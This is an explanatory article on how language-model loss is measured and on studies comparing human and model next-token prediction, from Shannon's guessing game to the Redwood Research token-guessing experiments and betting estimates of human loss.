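# Human next-token prediction and the meaning of human-level loss

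## What does a model's loss measure, and what could "human-level loss" mean?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on next-token prediction. Given the start of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the model so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model's average error on this task is its loss. People can attempt the same task, so researchers have tried to measure human performance too. Some forecasters treat a certain loss as "human-level" and estimate when models will reach it. The direct measurements are an odd basis for such forecasts, because people predict text worse than small, old models that write and reason far worse than people do.

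### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019), and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them. Tokenizers differ a good deal in how they split text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is between four and nine tokens long, depending on the model.

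At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Only the probability of the token that actually comes next counts toward the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the surprisal of "chocolate" is minus the logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over all the tokens in the text.

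Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that a token's surprisal is the smallest number of bits that can store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it. A better predictor therefore compresses text into a smaller file. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

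The penalty for confident error has no upper limit. Ivanov gives the extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns probability zero to a letter that eventually appears in the text.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after a certain opening half of all writers continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", while a model gives 90% to "tea" and 10% to "coffee". When "tea" comes, the surprisal is 0.15 bits; when "coffee" comes, it is 3.32 bits. Each happens half the time, so the expected loss is 1.74 bits. A predictor that knew the truth would give 50% to each and have a loss of exactly 1 bit. That 1 bit is the entropy, and no predictor can do better on average. The remaining 0.74 bits are the reducible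 loss, which a better model could remove. In general:

loss = text entropy + KL divergence between the true distribution and the model

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, for any model, expected loss is exactly the entropy of the next token plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, with both terms averaged over contexts. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible loss for a given amount of context. It is lower for a predictor that sees more of the document or knows who wrote it.

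In practice, we can measure only the sum of the text's inherent unpredictability and the model's error. A loss of 1.74 bits could come from a poor model of a coin flip or from a perfect model of something harder to predict. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) concludes that nobody can separate the two parts without asking people. A document contains only one continuation of each passage, such as "tea" or "coffee", so it doesn't show that both were equally likely. Finding that out would require giving the same opening to many writers.

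### Converting between units, and when it fails

Developers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats, so the 1.74 bits above are 1.20 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, or e (about 2.718) raised to the loss in nats. Both give the same value, here 3.3.

Some authors report loss per character and others per token or per word. The total number of bits for a passage stays the same, and only the divisor changes, so one multiplies a per-character loss by the average number of characters per token, or per word. A common rule of thumb puts a token at 4 characters or 0.75 words, which makes a word about 5.3 characters with its space. For a model with a loss of 1 bit per character, the rule gives:

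| Counted per | Loss in bits | Loss in nats | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| character | 1.0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| token | 4.0 | 2.77 | 16 |
| word | 5.3 | 3.70 | 40 |

All three rows describe the same model on the same text. Losses convert by multiplication and perplexities by powers, so perplexities of 16 and 40 can look like a large difference in quality when there is none.

The rule of thumb is also rough. Roberts and colleagues found that for most kinds of text the number of characters per token differs by 20–50% between the most and least compact tokenizers, and for numbers and emoji by 100%. Essays have about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. English words picked at random from a dictionary came to 0.35–0.45 words per token, far below the rule's 0.75. A careful conversion therefore requires counting the tokens in the text being measured.

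That count makes it possible to compare models that use different tokenizers. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran models from several families on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. The Mixtral tokenizer split it into 328,704 tokens, 13.8% more than the Llama 3 tokenizer. Splitting the same text into more tokens makes each token easier to predict on average, which lowers the perplexity per token. Taylor and McCoy correct for this by raising a model's perplexity to the power of its own token count divided by the reference count. The correction moved Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99 and Google's Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90, so Mixtral went from clearly better than Gemma to slightly worse.

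No such formula corrects for a difference in the text itself, because each text has its own unknown entropy. The most widely quoted comparison between people and a model sets a human perplexity of 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, pointed out that the two numbers come from different text collections, the human one from the One Billion Word benchmark and the model's from the Penn Treebank. They thought this a small problem in practice, since GPT-2 does only slightly worse on the first than on the second. (They found a much bigger problem with the 12, to which the end of this section returns.)

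A model's loss also depends on its training data, because text that resembles that data is easier to predict. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmark questions rather than loss on a fixed dataset to compare models trained on text collections from different years. In Ivanov's data, however, perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly across the base models (the versions trained only to predict text) of 19 open-weight reasoning models. Loss is therefore probably a decent guide to which of two models predicts better. The correlation gives much less support to a fixed threshold, because the same loss corresponds to a different level of skill on web text than on code.

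### From a loss to a date

A target value for the loss is attractive because loss is the one measure of a model that developers can predict before they train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of training data or the training compute, which is the total amount of calculation. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding: the loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A common form for compute C is

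L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where E stands for the text entropy and a and b come from the fit. A forecaster can run the formula backwards. Set L to the loss that counts as human-level, solve for C, and then ask in what year somebody will be able to afford that much compute.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the date of reaching human-level loss depends on the target. Say the entropy is 2.0 bits per token, today's best model has a loss of 2.4, and the scaling exponent b is 0.1. Getting to 2.2 halves the reducible loss, which takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. Getting to 2.1 takes about a million times the compute. If affordable compute grows fourfold a year, the first target is five years away and the second ten. A disagreement of 0.1 bits about where "human-level" lies therefore moves the date by five years, and a target of 2.0 is never reached because the loss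 only approaches the entropy.

The last step, converting compute into a year, needs further assumptions because training data and model designs also improve. In Patel and Han's experiments, which were small by the standards of the leading companies, training on 2025 data took a twelfth of the compute needed with 2019 data to reach the same benchmark results, and better model designs added a further factor of 3.7. Progress is also uneven. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

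OpenAI published those figures to argue for loss as a measure of models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the loss curve of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Neither curve shows which abilities correspond to which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody predicted which capabilities would fall where on the vertical axis. A trustworthy human-level value would tie at least one point on that axis to a known level of ability.

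### Three quantities under one name

People have used "human-level loss" to mean three quantities that can differ widely. Confusing them is the main source of error in this debate.

*Human prediction loss* is the loss a person gets when predicting text token by token. Shlegeris and colleagues define it just as for a model, as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the token that came next. It is hard to measure because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each position. The value also depends on who the person is and how much practice they have had. If this is the threshold for human-level loss, models passed it years ago, since people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 in the tests by Shlegeris and colleagues.

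*Text entropy* is the loss of a perfect predictor, and it is human only in the sense that humans wrote the text. Forecasters have nevertheless used it as the threshold for human-level loss, which makes some sense because a model with no reducible loss would continue any passage just as the whole population of writers does. But such a model would predict text far better than any person. When an article states the product of two seven-digit numbers, the author had a calculator and as much time as necessary, while the perfect predictor must immediately put nearly all its probability on the right digits. It must likewise predict the result of a long research project whenever that result follows from earlier text.

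*Task-equivalent loss* is the loss of a model that does a given job as well as a given group of people, for example one that fixes software bugs as reliably as junior programmers. This comes closest to what most forecasts are about. But loss describes only the base model. Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss in OpenAI's figures, despite being nearly three years apart.

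Ivanov measured this drift with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models. If it does even roughly, a task-equivalent loss is valid only for a given year and way of training, and later models will do the same job at a higher loss.

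Text entropy is always the lowest of the three targets, since no predictor can have a lower expected loss. Either of the other two can be the higher. A job that is easy for models has a high task-equivalent loss, perhaps higher than human prediction loss, while a hard job may require a loss close to the text's entropy. The same scaling law gives a past date for reaching human prediction loss, no date for reaching text entropy, and a date that depends on the job for reaching task-equivalent loss.

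The human perplexity of 12 that is quoted beside GPT-3's 20.5 is an estimate of a task-equivalent loss, where the task is writing sentences that pass for human. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, in which participants rated how human various sentences looked but did not predict text. Shen's team extrapolated from the ratings of weak models' sentences to the perplexity at which a model's sentences would look as human as real ones. Those who quote the figure present it as the human score at predicting text, which would suggest that people predict text better than GPT-3. Direct tests found the opposite.

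## How often do people guess the next token, compared with models?

Shlegeris and colleagues built a website with a guessing game that is the closest anyone has come to putting people in a language model's position. The player reads the start of a passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and types the token that seems most likely to come next. The site then reveals the real token, the player guesses the one after it, and so on. Sixty people were paid $30 an hour to play and made 18,530 guesses in total. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab behind the study, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality.

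The game measures top-1 accuracy, the share of positions at which the predictor's best guess is right. Shlegeris and colleagues used it because people can easily name a best guess. In a second experiment, they estimated people's loss indirectly. Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for near misses, so one player scored zero for guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned" and "drive" where it had "dedication". The player described these guesses in the comments on the 2022 forum post that first reported the results, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*.

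The average player guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time, and the 38 players who made at least 50 guesses were right 30% of the time. GPT-3 reached 56% on the same text. Every player also scored below GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M guesses about 48% of tokens correctly on the Pile, the large text collection its developers trained it on.

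### Unfamiliar tokens, missing characters and memorized text

The game used GPT-2's tokenizer, which attaches the space before a word to the word itself and splits many rarer words into pieces. People don't read in these units, and the players had not studied the tokenizer. The site blocked guesses that were not valid tokens, but a player who correctly expected a long word still had to guess where its first piece ended.

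For the journal version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore rescored people and models on whole words only. They kept a token if it began with a space, otherwise contained only letters, and came before another token that began with a space. That left 62% of the tokens, and on these the gap between people and models shrank considerably. On the other 38%, which include punctuation, word fragments and numbers, the gap must be wider than it is overall.

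It is hard to say how much of this comes from tokenization, because the filter also changes which words are tested. It removes many rare proper names, which models predict far better than people do, and every word directly before a comma or full stop. Players may also have guessed whole words more often when they were unsure, which would help them on the tokens that remain. Fabien Roger, who ran the extra analysis, considers tokenization a big reason for people's low scores. The jointly written paper makes a more cautious claim.

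Missing characters matter much less. Players could not enter a line break or certain broken characters on the site, and the team dropped the positions where one of these was the right answer, 6.3% of the total. If the players had gotten all of those positions right, their average would have risen only to about 33%.

Memorization would be a serious problem if the models had seen the test passages in training. GPT-Neo and its larger relative GPT-J may have seen some of them, because their training set, the Pile, may contain part of OpenWebText. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on random passages from the Pile's training set with their accuracy on passages the developers had held back. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1% on the training text and 48.3% on the held-back text. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 57.9% and 58.0%. Neither model did better on the training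 text, as it would have if its lead came from memorized passages. The check does not cover GPT-3, but the main result doesn't depend on that model, since GPT-Neo-125M already beat every player.

### Would practice help?

Seven players made more than 500 guesses each. Their accuracies were 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%, which average 29%, the same as everybody else. The spread is about what luck would produce among seven equally good players, since a score of 29% over 500 guesses has a standard error of two percentage points.

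Shlegeris and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that people don't improve quickly. By the usual rule of thumb, 500 tokens are about 375 words, so a player who made 500 guesses got feedback on less than two pages of text. The scores also seem to cover all of a player's guesses, which would largely hide any improvement toward the end. The amount of practice is unclear, since the paper mentions roughly five hours in one place and one to two hours in another.

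A commenter under the forum post pointed out that people who call DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo superhuman are comparing it with professionals who trained for years and were the best of a large population, while nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Someone replied with a guess that the best people would still lose to GPT-3 and might or might not lose to GPT-2. Someone else suggested testing this by letting people practice for a few days, measuring how much each doubling of practice time adds to their accuracy, and extrapolating.

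Nobody appears to have published a test with trained players, or to have repeated the game with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would presumably just widen the gap. Trained players could narrow it, so the lack of data on them leaves more uncertainty.

### How the claim changed between versions

Shlegeris and colleagues published their results three times, and their claim became weaker after peer review. In their December 2022 preprint, they compared people with the four sizes of GPT-3, the smallest of which is Ada. In the 2024 journal version, they replaced the smaller GPT-3 models with GPT-Neo and GPT-J and added the two checks on tokenization and memorized text.

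| | Forum post, 2022 | Preprint, 2022 | Journal version, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest model in the game | Fairseq-125M | GPT-3 Ada | GPT-Neo-125M |
| GPT-3's accuracy | 49% | 56% | 56% |
| Players who beat the smallest model | one | none | none |
| Small models named in the main claim | Fairseq-125M | GPT-3 Ada | GPT-Neo-1.3B, GPT-2-large |

The one player who beat Fairseq-125M had made only 70 guesses, so luck could explain it. The human figures are identical in all three versions, so GPT-3's rise from 49% to 56% must come from how the team ran or scored the model. The last row shows that the claim became weaker, since the small models in the final claim are several times larger than the one in the forum post. In the journal version's discussion, Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they still think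 it very unlikely that even the best people could beat substantially larger models.

Roger explained the change in a comment under the forum post, calling the original results "slightly overstated" and describing the study as a three-week project. He wrote that he no longer thinks "GPT-2-small is not clearly worse than humans". Read literally, this means he thinks GPT-2-small is clearly worse than people, but he probably used one negative too many and meant that he no longer thinks people are clearly worse than GPT-2-small. Only the second reading fits the journal version, in which GPT-2-small still does better than people in the second experiment. Roger remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models anyone uses in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B.

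### Guessing whole words

Other researchers have asked people to guess words, which avoids the tokenization problem. The oldest of these comparisons with a computer model come from Queen's University Belfast. They used an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often short sequences of words occur in its training text. The first study, *A Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance using Missing-Word Tests* (Owens, OʼBoyle and colleagues, 1997), removed words from texts and asked people for a ranked list of completions. The model did nearly as well as the people at naming the exact word, although it could use at most half of the context on average. People were better than the model at content words, such as nouns and verbs, which carry most of the meaning.

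Shlegeris and colleagues quote a human accuracy of 26% from this study, which tested eight people. That figure is probably too high for next-word prediction, because the participants also saw the words after the gap. A follow-up with 48 people, *A Missing-Word Test Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance* (Owens, Krüger and colleagues, 1999), found that people eventually guessed 56% of missing words when they saw the text on both sides and 30% when they saw only the preceding text.

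The follow-up also varied the amount of context. A participant first saw two words before the gap and guessed. If the guess was wrong, the screen showed more words, and the participant tried again, up to six times. The results for text from *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, with only the preceding words visible, were these:

| Preceding text shown | People | n-gram model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 words | 5% | 16% |
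| 4 words | 13% | 17% |
| 6 words | 16.5% | 17% |
| 8 words | 19% | 17% |
| rest of the sentence | 22.5% | 17% |
| one more sentence | 25% | 17% |

The figures are cumulative, so a word counts as guessed if the person got it at that step or an earlier one. This slightly inflates people's scores, since each wrong guess rules out a word. The model did better than people with a few words of context but worse with more than about six, because it could not use the extra text, while people still benefited from text a full sentence back. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of text. On transcripts of calls about train timetables, people reached 35.5% and the model 26%.

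The human advantage disappeared with later models, which can use long contexts. For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had people predict every word of a 30-minute podcast transcript of about 5,000 words. They split the story into six segments and recruited 50 people online for each. Participants listened to the story up to their segment, then guessed the segment word by word. They could see the last ten words on the screen, and the correct word appeared after each guess. The comparison model was the largest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released, which has 48 layers and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

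The average participant guessed 28% of the words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36%, while always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2's guess for each word with the most common human guess. Both were right on 27.6% of the words, only the human guess was right on a further 9.2%, and only GPT-2 was right on 8.4%. The most common human guess was therefore right on 36.8% of words, almost the same as GPT-2's 36.0%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% and 36% as support for their own result, but they describe the 28% as the score of an ensemble of 50 people, when it is the average score of a single person.

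"Human accuracy" on the same text was 28% or 37%, depending on whether it means one person or fifty people voting. That nine-point difference is nearly as large as the ten-point gap on the Pile between GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-J, a model about 50 times its size. Pooling guesses the same way in the OpenWebText game would require many people to play the same passages. A crowd might do noticeably better than 29% there, but matching GPT-3 would take a gain three times as large as the one on the podcast.

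The crowd and GPT-2 also often guessed the same words. Their top guesses matched in 49.1% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated with the probability GPT-2 gave it (r = 0.79). This correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 saw only the last two words, rose with longer context, and leveled off at about 100 words.

Psychologists have long used the cloze task, in which people complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___". The share of people who give a particular word is its cloze probability. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (2020) compared three neural models with people's guesses and found a close correspondence overall, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities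 and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites several more recent studies that also found meaningful differences, and examines which kinds of model come closer to people. These studies test how well a model predicts people's guesses. A model can do badly at this and still predict the text itself very well, because a typical person often guesses wrong.

### Memory for what came earlier

Much of a model's advantage may come from remembering the text so far. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested this in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, using passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each shown two to four times in a row. A hundred people watched the words appear one at a time, at 0.4 seconds per word. About every 13 words the display stopped, and they had ten seconds to type the next word with the previous ten words in view. The model was GPT-2-small,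 which the researchers had retrained to predict whole words, as the participants did.

On the first showing, people and GPT-2-small did about equally well and tended to predict the same words correctly (r = 0.87). On the second, GPT-2-small was nearly perfect, while people improved only modestly, although they knew in advance that the passages would repeat. For one passage, the correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third.

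Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to the model's attention heads, components that let it use earlier words. Some heads in the sixth of its 12 layers and in later ones find the previous occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it, which the model can then copy. When the researchers made the sixth-layer heads give less weight to distant words, following a curve that resembles human forgetting, the model behaved more like the participants on repeated passages. The remaining mismatch on held-out test words fell by 40%. However, the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss rose.

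Exact repetition of whole passages is rare outside the laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how much this kind of memory improves accuracy on a web page. But names, phrases and technical terms do recur within a document, and a model that can copy perfectly has an advantage in predicting them, even if it understands the content no better than a person does. The tie on the first showing also fits Roger's revised view that GPT-2-small and people perform similarly once the effects of tokenization are removed. The tie isn't conclusive, because Vaidya and colleagues deliberately tested a balance of common and rare words, which makes their accuracies hard to compare with those on running text.

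### Should the contest be fair?

The longest argument under the forum post was about whether the game measures people's ability to predict at all. One commenter argued that the model and the player do different tasks. A model receives text directly and does exactly what its training optimized. A person has to read a screen, reason consciously about the next token and type an answer, in a game they learned minutes ago. The commenter compared this to giving GPT-3 a robot body with a camera, having it play the game on a screen without any training, and concluding from its failure that it can't predict text.

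Others replied that this objection would apply to any contest between people and machines. AlphaGo would also have struggled if it had to look at a board and move the stones itself, but nobody thinks this makes it a weak Go player. They also saw no reason to care how well some part of the brain predicts words if the person can't use the prediction. The first commenter answered that Go players have at least trained for years at the game itself, and that few people care about token guessing except for what it might reveal about language ability in general.

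The disagreement depends on whether the brain predicts words better than people's typed guesses suggest. Goldstein and colleagues provide some evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words during ordinary listening. Nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, listened to the same podcast with no instruction to guess anything. The recordings contained information about an upcoming word as early as 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. The study doesn't show that these predictions are more accurate than the typed ones, let alone more accurate than GPT-3's.

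The argument for a hidden, stronger predictor was indirect. The commenter reasoned that brains and language models both acquire their skills by learning to predict, so people, who were better than GPT-3 at mathematics, reading and writing, must also be better at prediction. Another participant objected that people may be very good at anticipating what somebody is trying to say but poor at anticipating the exact wording. They would then score below GPT-3 on a measure that counts every token, however well they understand the text. This explanation seems more likely, although no experiment in the thread or the paper tests it directly.

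The comparison is also unfair because a language model has been trained on thousands of times more text than any person will ever read. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) similarly argues that when models are used to study human reading, their predictions may draw on long-term and short-term memory far beyond a person's. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that predicting web text sometimes requires broader knowledge than a person can remember.

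The difference in how much people and models have read matters when comparing how efficiently they learn, but not when comparing how well they predict web text. People learn far more efficiently, and the commenter who objected to the game estimated that they surpass the language models of 2022 after the equivalent of less than a billion tokens.

Forecasters who treat human accuracy or loss as a threshold have a harder problem, because models' lead comes partly from knowing rare names and remembering phrases. A model could use this knowledge to beat people at guessing tokens and still lack most of their abilities, as GPT-2 did. The commenter proposed estimating a task-equivalent loss from tests of reading, writing and mathematics instead of asking people to guess tokens.

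## What loss do people get when their probabilities are estimated?

Loss depends on how sure people were and what else they thought possible, and counting correct guesses ignores both. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so researchers have had to infer them. They have counted how many guesses people need, asked people to bet on the next letter, and asked them to compare two candidate tokens.

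A seemingly simpler way to estimate people's probabilities is to use cloze probabilities, the shares of people who name each word. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that the number of participants limits which differences in probability the cloze task can capture. With 50 participants, the smallest share above zero is 2%, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually get zero. A single word in the text that nobody named makes the crowd's loss infinite. Researchers can replace the zeros with a small number, but the loss then depends heavily on which number they choose.

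### Counting guesses

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know the entropy of English. For an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, tables of letter frequencies gave 4.03 bits per character with no context, 3.32 bits given the previous character and 3.1 bits given the previous two. He had no tables for longer sequences, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) he used people's predictions instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

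The subject saw a text up to some point and guessed the next character until the guess was right. The experimenter recorded the number of attempts. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 on the first attempt, 8 on the second and 3 on the third. Eight characters took more than five attempts.

To get from attempts to entropy, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of attempt numbers, the twin could restore the whole text by guessing at each position and stopping at the stated attempt. The list therefore contains as much information as the text, and the entropy of the text cannot exceed the entropy calculated from how often each number occurs. If q1 is the share of characters that took one attempt, q2 the share that took two, and so on, the two bounds are:

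upper bound = −(q1 · log2 q1 + q2 · log2 q2 + q3 · log2 q3 + …)

lower bound = 1 · (q1 − q2) · log2 1 + 2 · (q2 − q3) · log2 2 + 3 · (q3 − q4) · log2 3 + …

Suppose a subject needs one attempt for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%. The upper bound is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.216 + 0.216, or about 1.02 bits. In the lower bound, the first term is zero because log2 1 is zero, and the third is zero because q3 equals q4. The second term is 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10 and the fourth is 4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.40, so the lower bound is 0.50 bits.

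The bounds are far apart because the number of attempts doesn't show when the subject was sure and when they were guessing blindly, so very different texts can produce the same record. In one text, every character could be equally hard to predict, with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% for the four most likely letters. In another, 70% of characters could be certain, 10% could be split evenly between two letters, and 20% could be split evenly among four. The second text also gives a record of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, but it is only half as unpredictable. The lecture slides *Evaluating the Human Language Model* explain that the upper bound assumes a single distribution for all characters, while the lower bound assumes a series of uniform ones.

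For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject could consult tables of letter and word frequencies and a dictionary. With 100 preceding letters known, the subject was right on the first attempt 80 times out of 100 and on the second attempt 7 times. After some smoothing, these results gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character and a lower bound of 0.6. With only 14 letters known, the bounds were 2.1 and 1.2.

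These figures are rough. More context can only lower the true bounds, but the measured upper bound rose from 1.8 bits with 7 letters known to 2.3 bits with 11. A hundred guesses per context length are evidently too few to determine a value to within a few tenths of a bit. The experiment also involved very few people. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's wife was the only subject. Shannon's paper thanks Mary Shannon and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experiments, so there may have been two.

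### What the range of 0.6 to 1.3 describes

Shannon's range bounds the entropy of text, so it describes the guesser only indirectly. The upper bound comes closest to a human loss. It is the loss you would get by always putting 80% on the subject's first guess, 7% on the second and so on. The subject supplies the ranking of the letters, and the experimenter sets the probabilities after seeing all the results.

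The subject's own loss could be lower than the assistant's, because a person knows that "u" after "q" is nearly certain and that the first letter of a new sentence is not. It could also be higher, because people are often bad at putting numbers on their confidence. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly distinguishes Shannon's game, where the goal is to best predict the real character, from language modeling, where the goal is to estimate its probability.

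The lower bound isn't anyone's loss, although some forecasts have used it as a human-level value. It holds only for an ideal guesser, who always names letters in order of their true probabilities. A worse guesser spreads the attempts more widely, which raises the calculated lower bound, possibly above the true entropy. Shannon acknowledged this but argued from rough calculations that the effect is more than offset, because even an ideal guesser's lower bound is normally below the entropy. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) quotes a later description of the 0.6 figure as a "lower bound to an upper bound", which has limited meaning.

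### Repeating the guessing game

Smaller repeats of the guessing game gave higher values than the original. Jamison and Jamison (1968) tested two subjects with 100 letters of context and got upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits per character. Moradi and colleagues (1998) had one person guess passages from the romance novel *Scruples II*. The upper bound was about 1.6 at 32 characters of context and didn't improve with more. When they gave eight people passages from four books, the values ranged from 1.62 to 3.00. Some of that spread must come from the books, since the original experiment found that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were harder to guess than ordinary literary prose.

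Ren and colleagues ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, in capital letters and without punctuation. 683 people made 172,954 predictions, about a hundred times as many as Shannon collected. Each participant got only as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so most never reached the end.

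Participants were right on the first attempt less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence. This rose to more than 50% once they had seen one character, and to nearly 80% by the hundredth character. The upper bound was 1.41 bits per character with about 70 characters of context, the longest context with enough data.

Ren and colleagues also used their large sample to check how much a small one distorts the result. They drew random subsets of 100 sessions, where a session is one person's attempt at one sentence, and calculated the bound for each subset. The mean was 1.34, and nine in ten of the results lay between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions the mean was 1.41. Small samples give lower results because they tend to miss rare events that add to the entropy, such as a letter that takes 20 guesses. Shannon's 1.3 is therefore probably somewhat too low for his own subject and text.

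Ren and colleagues' final estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits. They kept the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character and extrapolated the trend to unlimited context. This is reasonable for estimating the entropy of text, because better guessers give a tighter bound. But 1.22 bits is too low as a human loss, and 1.41 describes ordinary participants better. Choosing sessions by their results selects lucky guesses and easy sentences as well as skilled people, and no participant had unlimited context. Some participants may also have looked up the sentences online, which the researchers could not prevent.

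### Betting on the next letter

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King published a method that captures how sure people are of their predictions. Subjects bet on the next character instead of guessing it. A subject starts with one unit of money and divides all of it among the 27 possible characters. The game pays 27 times the amount placed on the character that comes next, and the other bets are lost. The subject then divides the new total among the 27 options for the following character, and so on.

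With these odds, a person with no idea can put 1/27 on each character and never gain or lose anything. Knowledge of English makes the money grow. Suppose a subject puts 90% on the right character, then 50%, then 10%. The money grows to 27 × 0.9 × 27 × 0.5 × 27 × 0.1, which is about 886 units. The loss follows from a formula that Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives for the entropy estimate:

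loss = log2 27 − (1/n) · log2 S

where n is the number of characters and S the final amount of money. Here that is 4.755 − 9.791/3, or 1.49 bits per character. The average surprisal of the three bets is (0.15 + 1 + 3.32)/3, which is also 1.49. The two must agree, because the logarithm of the winnings is the loss with its sign reversed and a constant added. A bettor whose stakes match the true probabilities does best in the long run, and Debowski (2018) states the corresponding theorem: over a long enough text, no betting scheme can bring this figure below the entropy.

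Betting is the only one of the three methods that yields a person's loss directly, without bounds or assumptions about the guesser. It is also tedious. Twelve Stanford students and professors each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*, or four minutes per character. Ren and colleagues tried a similar design online but went back to counting guesses because most participants gave up before finishing.

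The twelve subjects' losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, with an average of 1.59. In a second experiment, two people bet on up to 220 characters from a popular psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30. The most widely quoted result, 1.25, comes from a weighted average of the twelve subjects' bets and is lower than any individual's result. In the podcast experiment in the previous section, the crowd also did better than its average member.

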